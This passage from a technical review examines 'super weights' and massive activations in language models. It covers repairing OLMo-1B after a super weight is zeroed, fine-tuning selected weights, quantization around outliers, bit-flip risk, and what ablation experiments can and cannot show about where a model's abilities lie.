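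The model by Park and colleagues suggests that a model can train on a trillion tokens without developing outliers, though theirs is smaller. Two released mixture-of-experts models, Moonlight and OLMoE, may also lack them, since Ali and colleagues found no super experts in either. But neither has a counterpart that differs only in having super experts, so we can't tell from them whether lacking super experts has a downside.

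## Can a model be repaired, fine-tuned or compressed around its super weights?

The easiest way to repair a model that has lost its super weight is to restore that single number. It is less clear whether other weights could take over its function.

### Repairing OLMo-1B with one row

The blog post that described OLMo-1B's collapse also tested a repair. After zeroing the super weight at [1764, 1710] in the down-projection of layer 1, its author froze the damaged model and added one trainable vector, Δ, to row 1764 of that matrix:

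`new row = damaged row + Δ`

The row has 8,192 entries, one for each intermediate channel. Training adjusted Δ so that the model's next-token predictions matched those of the intact model, a technique called distillation. The training took 400 steps of two texts each on a laptop without a graphics processor.

| OLMo-1B, sample of WikiText-2 | Loss per token | Perplexity | Divergence from the intact model |
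|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| One super weight zeroed | 7.97 | 2,884 | 5.03 |
| After training the row | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models' probabilities match for every token. The repair undid about 93% of the increase in loss, though perplexity stayed 45% above normal. The model stopped repeating itself and placed Tokyo in Japan.

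Row 1764 writes only to residual channel 1764, so the repair must have worked through that channel. It most likely rebuilt the massive activation from other intermediate channels that are active on the first token. Measuring the activation before and after the repair would test this.

The author concludes that the patch did not relearn the deleted weight, because its cosine with the original row was only about 0.13. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The patch had a length of 3.01 and the original row a length of 1.14, so their dot product was

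`0.13 × 3.01 × 1.14 ≈ 0.45`

Restoring a weight of 0.67 would by itself contribute 0.67², or 0.45. A patch could therefore fully restore a weight of that size and still have a cosine of 0.13, as long as it also changed many other entries.

Another test supports the author's conclusion better. Performance got much worse when the author kept only the 16 largest entries of the patch. A restored super weight would probably have been among those 16 and would have kept the model working.

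The patch may also have enlarged OLMo-1B's other super weight, at [1764, 8041] in the same row. The patch's values at positions 1710 and 8041 would show whether it restored one super weight or strengthened the other.

This informal study tested one repair on one model, with a small evaluation. But its result fits the one from Qwen3-4B, where fine-tuning removed most of the damage from masking the first token. In both cases, a little training was enough to compensate for a loss that was otherwise disastrous.

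### Training only the largest weights

Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights or adds a small set of new ones. Subramanian and colleagues asked whether training only the most important weights would be enough. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy and tested them on 2,376 others.

They compared this with LoRA, a common method that freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

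`W_new = W + (α/r) · B · A`

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. OLMo-1B's down-projections have 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 17 million entries each. With a rank of 8, LoRA trains only 81,920 numbers per matrix but still changes every entry.

| What training could change | Trained numbers | OLMo-1B, % correct | OLMo-7B, % correct |
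|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7 | 73.3 |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| "Super weights" | 8,192 | about 25 | about 25 |
| 4,096 "super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2 | – |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8 | – |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.9 | 77.3 |

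Training the super weights reduced both models to chance performance, while training 4,096 random weights slightly improved OLMo-1B. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that an important weight isn't necessarily a good one to train by itself.

However, nearly all of the weights they trained were probably not super weights. In their methods section, they describe ranking all weights by size and training the largest, but in their limitations section they say they used the coordinates published by Yu and colleagues. That list has at most four entries for either model, so a set of 100 contains at least 96 weights that are not on it, and a set of 8,192 consists almost entirely of such weights. Only two weights in each model were part of a removal test that showed harm.

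The experiment shows that training a model's largest weights can break it, but not that the super weights are responsible. Training changed the selected weights by 8% on average and by 31% at most. Halving or tripling Llama-7B's super weight barely affects the model's performance, so a change of this size in one or two super weights seems unlikely to cause a collapse, unless OLMo is much more sensitive. Changing many large weights at once is a more likely cause.

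The collapse may also have happened because the learning rate was too high for these weights. Subramanian and colleagues used 0.0001 in every training experiment. AdamW's rescaling gives all weights steps of similar size, but the same step does more damage if the weight multiplies a large activation.

Their own explanation is that the loss curves very sharply around super weights, so even small changes do harm. They tested this on 240 pairs, each with one candidate super weight and one random weight from the same matrix. The curvature at the candidate was up to 75 times that at the random weight, but the median ratio was 0.86. Most candidates were no more sensitive than the random weight, as one would expect if most of them were not super weights.

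The random-weight control was run with only one seed, and only on OLMo-1B. The gap of 38 points between random and large weights is too big for the choice of seed to explain, especially since every run with large weights collapsed in both models. The smaller differences are less reliable. LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.9% in the main comparison but averaged 62.9% over 10 seeds, below the result for random weights. On OLMo-7B it averaged 66.1%, which is worse than no training.

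A cleaner experiment would train the 4,096 largest weights with the known super weights frozen and, in a separate run, train only the known super weights. If the model collapsed in the first run but not the second, super weights would have little to do with the failure.

### Choosing weights by a pruning score

Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, chose weights by a score that also takes the input into account:

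`score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖`

Here ‖X_j‖ is the length of the vector of values that input channel j takes over a sample of text. The pruning method Wanda uses the same score to decide which weights to delete. A super weight should score very high, because it is large and multiplies an enormous input.

They trained on arithmetic problems, updating either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring weights. This was about 5.6 million weights in Llama-3.2-1B and 21 million in Llama-3-8B. They chose the learning rate separately for each method, which avoids one weakness of the previous study. The table gives average accuracy on six arithmetic tests. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

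| Model and training | Before training | Highest-scoring weights | Lowest-scoring weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, three epochs | 23.1% | 26.1% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three epochs | 12.6% | 29.8% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one epoch | 12.6% | 44.9% | 37.0% |

After three epochs, training the weights that matter least for the model's existing behaviour gave much better results. Ilin and colleagues suggest that training can change these weights freely without disturbing what the model already does. But in the smaller model the order was the opposite after one epoch, and each result comes from a single seed.

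After its highest-scoring weights were trained, Llama-3-8B solved 88% of the problems in MultiArith but only 5% in AddSub, although both consist of short arithmetic word problems. A model that could no longer process language would fail both, so Llama-3-8B's low score isn't a general collapse either.

This study also can't isolate the effect of a few super weights, because it trained millions of weights. Super weights don't seem to need special protection during ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA on the attention matrices doesn't change a super weight in a down-projection, and LoRA on the down-projections can change super weights along with everything else, yet OLMo-1B improved.

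### Why one extreme value spoils a whole block

Super weights matter more directly for quantization. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a matrix into blocks and gives each block a set of evenly spaced levels. With N bits per value there are 2^N levels:

`step = (max − min) / (2^N − 1)`

`code = round((x − min) / step)`

`restored value = min + step · code`

(Yu and colleagues print 2^(N−1) − 1 in the first formula, which would leave half of the levels unused and is probably a slip.)

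Suppose a block of six weights is stored with 4 bits each. If the block includes the largest weight, the step between adjacent stored values is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. If that weight is stored separately, the step for the other five is 0.06 / 15 = 0.004.

| Original weight | Restored, all six together | Restored, largest stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| −0.030 | −0.03 | −0.030 |
| −0.017 | −0.03 | −0.018 |
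| −0.005 | −0.03 | −0.006 |
| 0.011 | −0.03 | 0.010 |
| 0.030 | 0.07 | 0.030 |
| 1.470 | 1.47 | 1.470 |

The extreme value itself survives. The damage falls on the ordinary weights, four of which become identical.

Smaller blocks limit the damage because an outlier affects only its own block, but every block must store its own step and minimum. At 16 bits each, these add half a bit per weight in a block of 64 weights, and less than a hundredth of a bit per weight in a block of 4,096.

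Another option is clipping, which caps extreme weights before rounding. Capping the largest weight above at 0.03 would preserve the precision of the others. But if that weight were a super weight, losing 98% of its value would probably damage the model almost as much as deleting it.

### Holding out the super weight and its activation

Yu and colleagues therefore clip all the outliers, quantize the matrix and then restore the super weight to its original 16-bit value. They also replace the massive activation with the median before quantization and restore it afterwards.

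They tested the activation method with 8-bit weights and activations:

| WikiText-2 perplexity | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit | 8-bit, activation held out | Share of the increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
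| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

Handling one value helped a lot in OLMo and moderately in the first three Llama models. In those Llama models, it gave 71 to 83% of the improvement that SmoothQuant gave. SmoothQuant is an established method that rescales every channel and needs sample text to choose the scales.

Holding out the activation spike barely helped Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Yu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's learned normalisation scale already suppresses the spike. Llama-2-7B has massive activations in two channels, so if only one is held out, the other may still stretch the quantisation scale.

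Quantizing Llama-7B's weights to 4 bits with round-to-nearest lowered its average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.6% with blocks of 8 by 8 weights, and to 66.2% with blocks of 64 by 64. Clipping the outliers and restoring the super weight made accuracy fall more slowly as block size increased.

According to the abstract, this allows much larger blocks, but the caption of the relevant plot says only that block sizes scale "slightly more gracefully". The comparison also changes two things, since the plain method neither clips outliers nor restores the super weight. Testing clipping alone would show how much of the benefit comes from restoring the super weight.

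Independent evidence supports clipping most outliers. *ICQuant* (2025) estimated the sensitivity of weights in two channels of Llama-2-7B and found that the largest weights were less sensitive than those near the middle of the range. This estimate relies on gradients, which can miss a super weight, so it doesn't justify clipping every outlier.

Other methods protected super weights before anyone had identified them. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights in 16 bits, which is more than three million weights in Llama-7B, and Yu and colleagues found that these always include the super weight. AWQ multiplies important weight channels by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor. It multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by 12, which makes the rounding error 12 times smaller relative to the weight if the rounding step stays the same.

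### How newer methods handle outliers

Outliers have become a bigger problem as engineers move from 8 bits to 4. *Activation Outliers Matter* (2026) explains that a shared scale works well with 256 levels but becomes unreliable with 16. *CodeQuant2* (2026) describes three main remedies: storing outliers with more bits, rescaling channels and rotating the vectors.

Rotation multiplies the activations by a matrix R that preserves lengths and multiplies the weights by its inverse, so the result stays the same:

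`W x = (W R⁻¹)(R x)`

A suitable R spreads a spike evenly over all channels. For example, a single value of 2,000 in a vector with 4,096 channels becomes 4,096 values of about 31, because 2,000 / √4,096 ≈ 31.

This is still a wide range if the other values are around 0.2. With 4 bits, 15 steps have to cover everything from −31 to 31, so each step is about 4. *SmoothRot* (2025) reports that rotation handles massive activations better than rescaling, but that rotation alone can increase the error at 4 bits when outliers are extreme. Its method rescales the channels before rotating them.

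Some 2026 methods adapt the number format or the blocks instead. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) gives the largest value in each block 6 bits of precision rather than 4. *OCGQuant* (2026) changes which channels share a block, so that outliers degrade fewer ordinary values. It finds especially extreme activations at the input of the down-projection, which is also where researchers look for a spike when they search for super weights.

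The attention sinks that massive activations create may need protection too. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) compresses most of these to 4 bits but keeps those of the first four tokens at 16 bits, because errors in heavily attended tokens affect the output more.

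This precaution isn't always necessary. *SoloQ* (2026) tested models that generate text by gradually filling in blocks of tokens and found that keeping the sink token at full precision made little difference with 4-bit storage. It predicts that protection will matter mainly at lower precision.

### Could a random hardware fault hit the super weight?

Memory errors occasionally change a stored number. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights and one known super weight, so the chance that a fault in one random weight hits the super weight is

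`1 / 6,700,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰`

If a million copies of the model each had one such fault, the chance that at least one fault hit the super weight would be about 0.015%.

A bit flip that hits the super weight might still do no harm. The 16-bit format FP16 has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping a fraction bit changes a weight by at most half its value, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves it. Llama-7B tolerates all of these changes in its super weight. That leaves at most five harmful bits out of 16, which lowers the chance that a random bit flip does harm through the super weight to about 1 in 21 billion.

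Bit flips in ordinary weights are a greater risk. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight smaller than 1 multiplies it by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,300. About one random flip in 16 hits this bit. Even if only one in a million of these flips did serious damage, they would break the model more than a thousand times as often as flips in the super weight.

Someone who corrupts a model deliberately can choose which weights to damage. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found that disabling about 1,500 selected weights brought Llama-3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of their tests.

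## Does the collapse show that a model's ability sits in one weight?

A single weight can't contain a model's ability to produce text, because it can't hold enough information. In Llama-7B, the super weight is a 16-bit number, so it has at most 65,536 possible values. That is only enough to specify one token from a vocabulary of 32,000, which takes 15 bits. The model also works about as well with half or three times the original value, so most of those 16 bits are unused.

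Zeroing the super weight leaves the other 6.7 billion parameters unchanged. Researchers have offered several partly conflicting explanations for why those parameters stop producing text without it.

### Necessary parts and stored abilities

A part can be necessary for a function without storing it. Suppose a network computes

`f(x) = w · g(x)`

where w is one number and g has a billion trained parameters. Setting w to zero makes the output zero for every input. Yet everything the network has learned about how inputs differ is in g, and restoring w brings all of it back.

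Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a system that engineers understand completely to show how easily removing parts of a system can mislead researchers about how it works. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

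Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding bits, and one game may need an operation that another doesn't. The processor also reads its instructions from memory, so the game isn't in the transistors.

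The comparison is limited because about 44% of the chip's transistors are necessary for all three games, whereas Llama-7B can still work after careful pruning removes half its weights. An indispensable weight is therefore much more surprising than an indispensable transistor. But in both systems, the damage alone doesn't show what the missing part did.

Even correctly locating an ability may explain little about how it works. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. All the computers with a faulty display have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

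Yu and colleagues also infer a weight's function from the effects of removing it. They conclude that super weights suppress stopwords because stopwords such as "the" became more likely after the removal. But a model that makes less use of context may predict common words more often, whichever part has failed. A fair test would damage the model in some other way until perplexity rose by the same amount. If stopwords became just as likely, the shift would be a general effect of damage.

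### A small set of critical components

Qin and colleagues come closest to saying that the ability depends on a special component. They compare their critical neurons to the few specialised nerve cells that, according to a claim from neuroscience, each have a major influence on particular brain functions. They think that critical neurons control core language processing and that masking them causes a loss of semantic information.

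Their best evidence is that performance fails on many kinds of task. When they masked between three and seven neurons in three models with at least 70 billion parameters, all three models scored zero on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

However, a score of zero doesn't show that a model has lost its knowledge. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond should score about 25%, so the damaged models that scored zero must have given no usable answers. Two of them replied to simple questions with rows of backslashes.

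Some of the tests also didn't measure the ability they were named for. The coding test counted responses that contained code, whether or not the code worked. One mathematics test checked for signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and the word "therefore", rather than a correct answer. These results show that the models could no longer write. Comparing the probabilities of the four GPQA options would better test whether any knowledge survived.

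Qin and colleagues argue that their result is more severe than that of Yu and colleagues, whose interventions only reduced accuracy. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Most of Yu and colleagues' tests only have the model choose among given answers. The exception is LAMBADA, on which the damaged Llama-7B also scored almost zero.

Their explanation of how the critical neurons work together is also doubtful. They describe a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, so removing one should disable the rest. But in the two Llama-3.2 models where they tested every combination, the four neurons behaved like backups for one another, since any one of them was almost enough to keep the model working.

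### A constant that later layers depend on

Sun, Chen and colleagues hold that massive activations act as fixed bias terms, mainly because replacing them with their averages did no harm.

They also tested whether a model would still develop massive activations if it had another source for the constant. They gave each attention head an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, both learned in training and the same for every text:

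`shares = softmax(q · [k_1, ..., k_T, k′] / √d)`

`output = shares applied to [v_1, ..., v_T, v′]`

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an added sink token at the start of each text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. The constant seems to have moved from the activations into ordinary parameters. They acknowledge that they tried this only on a small model.

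The idea would also explain where the spikes occur. Every later token can attend to the first token, so a constant stored there is available to all of them. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information.

Jonas and Kording describe one demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is being able to replace it with an artificial substitute. The massive activations of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B meet this standard because a few fixed numbers can replace them.

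So far, the constant explains the massive activation better than it explains the super weight. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation in Llama-7B, they undid only about 10% of the increase in loss from removing the weight, though their experiment may have missed other spiking tokens.

### A by-product of the architecture

Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as an artifact of pre-norm transformers, in which extreme values can build up in the residual stream. In their account, models use these activations to create attention sinks but don't strictly need them to do so. Their main evidence is that models with a different normalisation had much smaller massive activations but still had attention sinks, with no loss in perplexity.

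Spike size also doesn't track quality when the architecture stays the same. Doubling the amount of training text improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

This is compatible with the view that massive activations are indispensable, because a trained model can depend on them even if a different design could learn to work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters", which is close to calling them bias terms.

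The two groups do differ on what attention needs. Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasise a constant, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues emphasise a gate that responds to the text. Besides the gates that removed most sinks, the latter group tried gates that depended only on the token's position or its original embedding:

| Gate depends on | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
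| Current vector, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Original token embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

So a head apparently needs to adjust its output to the context. A constant spike can still allow this, because the sink's key and value stay the same but each token's query determines how much attention the sink receives. The sink's effect therefore varies with the text. The extra key and value in the small GPT-2 model work the same way.

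### How much of the damage comes from using zero?

Zero is a very unusual value for an activation that is normally around 2,500, and later layers never had to handle it during training. Part of the collapse could therefore come from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

Qin and colleagues ran their rescaling test on two models, with these perplexities:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
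|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Multiplying by zero did the most harm in both models, which Qin and colleagues take as support for masking. But the results also count against their claim that the damage comes from lost information. Multiplying a value by 0.3 preserves almost all of its information, because dividing by 0.3 would recover the original, yet it still did enormous damage. Replacing massive activations with their average removes the information, and that did no harm in the Llama-2 models.

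In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) give a way to separate these two kinds of damage. They consider "total" ablations, which replace a part's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. This value can be zero, the part's mean output, or its output on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). The ablation gap Δ is the resulting increase in loss.

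Optimal ablation uses whichever constant a* gives the lowest loss. No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. If the replacement A is random and unrelated to the input, its expected loss is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

`average of loss(A) ≥ minimum of loss(a) = loss(a*)`

Any damage Δ − Δ_opt beyond the optimal gap can't come from missing information, because the constant a* contains no information about the input either. Li and Janson attribute this excess to "spoofing", in which the replacement value acts as a false signal to the rest of the model.

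Llama-2-13B is a good case for this calculation because its massive activations occur only on the first token. Zeroing them raised WikiText perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, so

`Δ_zero = ln(5,729 / 4.88) ≈ 7.07`

Setting them to their mean left perplexity at 4.88. Allowing for rounding, that gap is at most about 0.002, and the optimal gap can't be larger. So by this definition, more than 99.9% of the damage from zeroing is spoofing.

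The activations can still be important, because optimal ablation assigns no importance to a value that never changes, even if the model can't work without it.

Optimal ablation is also of little use for a single weight. The weight is already a constant, and the best replacement would be close to its trained value, so almost every weight would appear unimportant. Yu and colleagues in effect ran a small search of this kind when they looked for the best scaling factor, and the best one barely improved accuracy. Zeroing a weight is a reasonable way to remove a connection, but it can still put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

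The method is practical for activations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its parts, starts each replacement at the part's mean activation, then adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss stops improving. The same procedure could test whether the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found carry information or just supply constants.

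Qin and colleagues ruled out rounding and overflow as causes of the collapse in three small models. The damaged models' perplexities were almost identical with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

They also tried to rule out normalisation as a cause by removing one normalisation step at a time from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. With the critical neurons masked, perplexity remained between about 67,000 and 3.8 million. This is weaker evidence, because the other normalisation steps could still magnify the values left after masking. Removing a step also puts the model in another state that did not occur in training.

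### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The main experiments bear on the four explanations as follows:

| Evidence | Component that processes language | Constant that later layers depend on | By-product of the architecture | Damage from using zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting massive activations to their mean does no harm | Against | Strongly for | Neutral | Strongly for |
| Restoring Llama-7B's activation undoes about 10% of the added loss | For, if the weight has another role | Against, unless the test missed spiking tokens | Neutral | Against, if zeroing the activation is the supposed cause |
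| Training one row of OLMo-1B undoes about 93% of the added loss | Against, since other weights can compensate | For, if the row rebuilds the constant | Weakly for | Neutral |
| Models with much smaller spikes reach normal perplexity | Against, as a general rule | Neutral, since the constant may be elsewhere | Strongly for | Neutral |
| OLMo-7B and Qwen3 still beat guessing on multiple-choice tests | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

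The last three explanations can all be true of the same model. The architecture makes spikes easy to form, later layers come to depend on the constant the spikes supply, and zeroing the weight replaces that constant with a value that never occurs in normal use.

Explanations of the collapse differ most on whether the model loses a component that processes language or a constant that carries no information about the text. Mean-ablation favours the constant in the two Llama-2 models. The models that Qin and colleagues studied could be different, and replacing the activations of their critical neurons with averages would test this directly.

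Removing a spike also magnifies the token's other values, which makes it harder to separate the effect of losing a constant from the side effects of zeroing. Fully masking the first token in Qwen3-4B avoided this problem, and the result suggests that losing the constant can do severe damage by itself.

### What a large ablation effect supports

A large ablation effect shows that a particular trained model performs badly on particular tests when one part is replaced with a particular value. It doesn't show that the part stores the lost ability, that its function is to prevent the symptoms that appear, or that a model trained differently would need it.

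A small effect can be just as misleading, as the critical neurons that compensate for each other in the two Llama-3.2 models show.

Claims about importance therefore need several controls:

- Remove comparable parts as well, as Yu and colleagues did with 7,000 other large weights.
- Try more than one replacement for an activation. If even the best constant does serious harm, the activation probably carries information that the model uses.
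- Restore the effect through which the part is supposed to act. A partial recovery means that either the explanation or the restoration is incomplete.
- Measure free text, perplexity and the ranking of fixed answers separately, because a single test can make the damage look either total or mild.
- Test narrow tasks. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Producing text likewise depends on many operations at once, so its failure gives little indication of which one the missing part supported.
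- Retrain briefly with the part still missing. If a few hundred steps restore most of the performance, as they did in OLMo-1B, the rest of the model probably still had most of what it needed to produce text. The comparison should include an equally damaged model with a different part missing, since retraining can also teach a model things it had lost.
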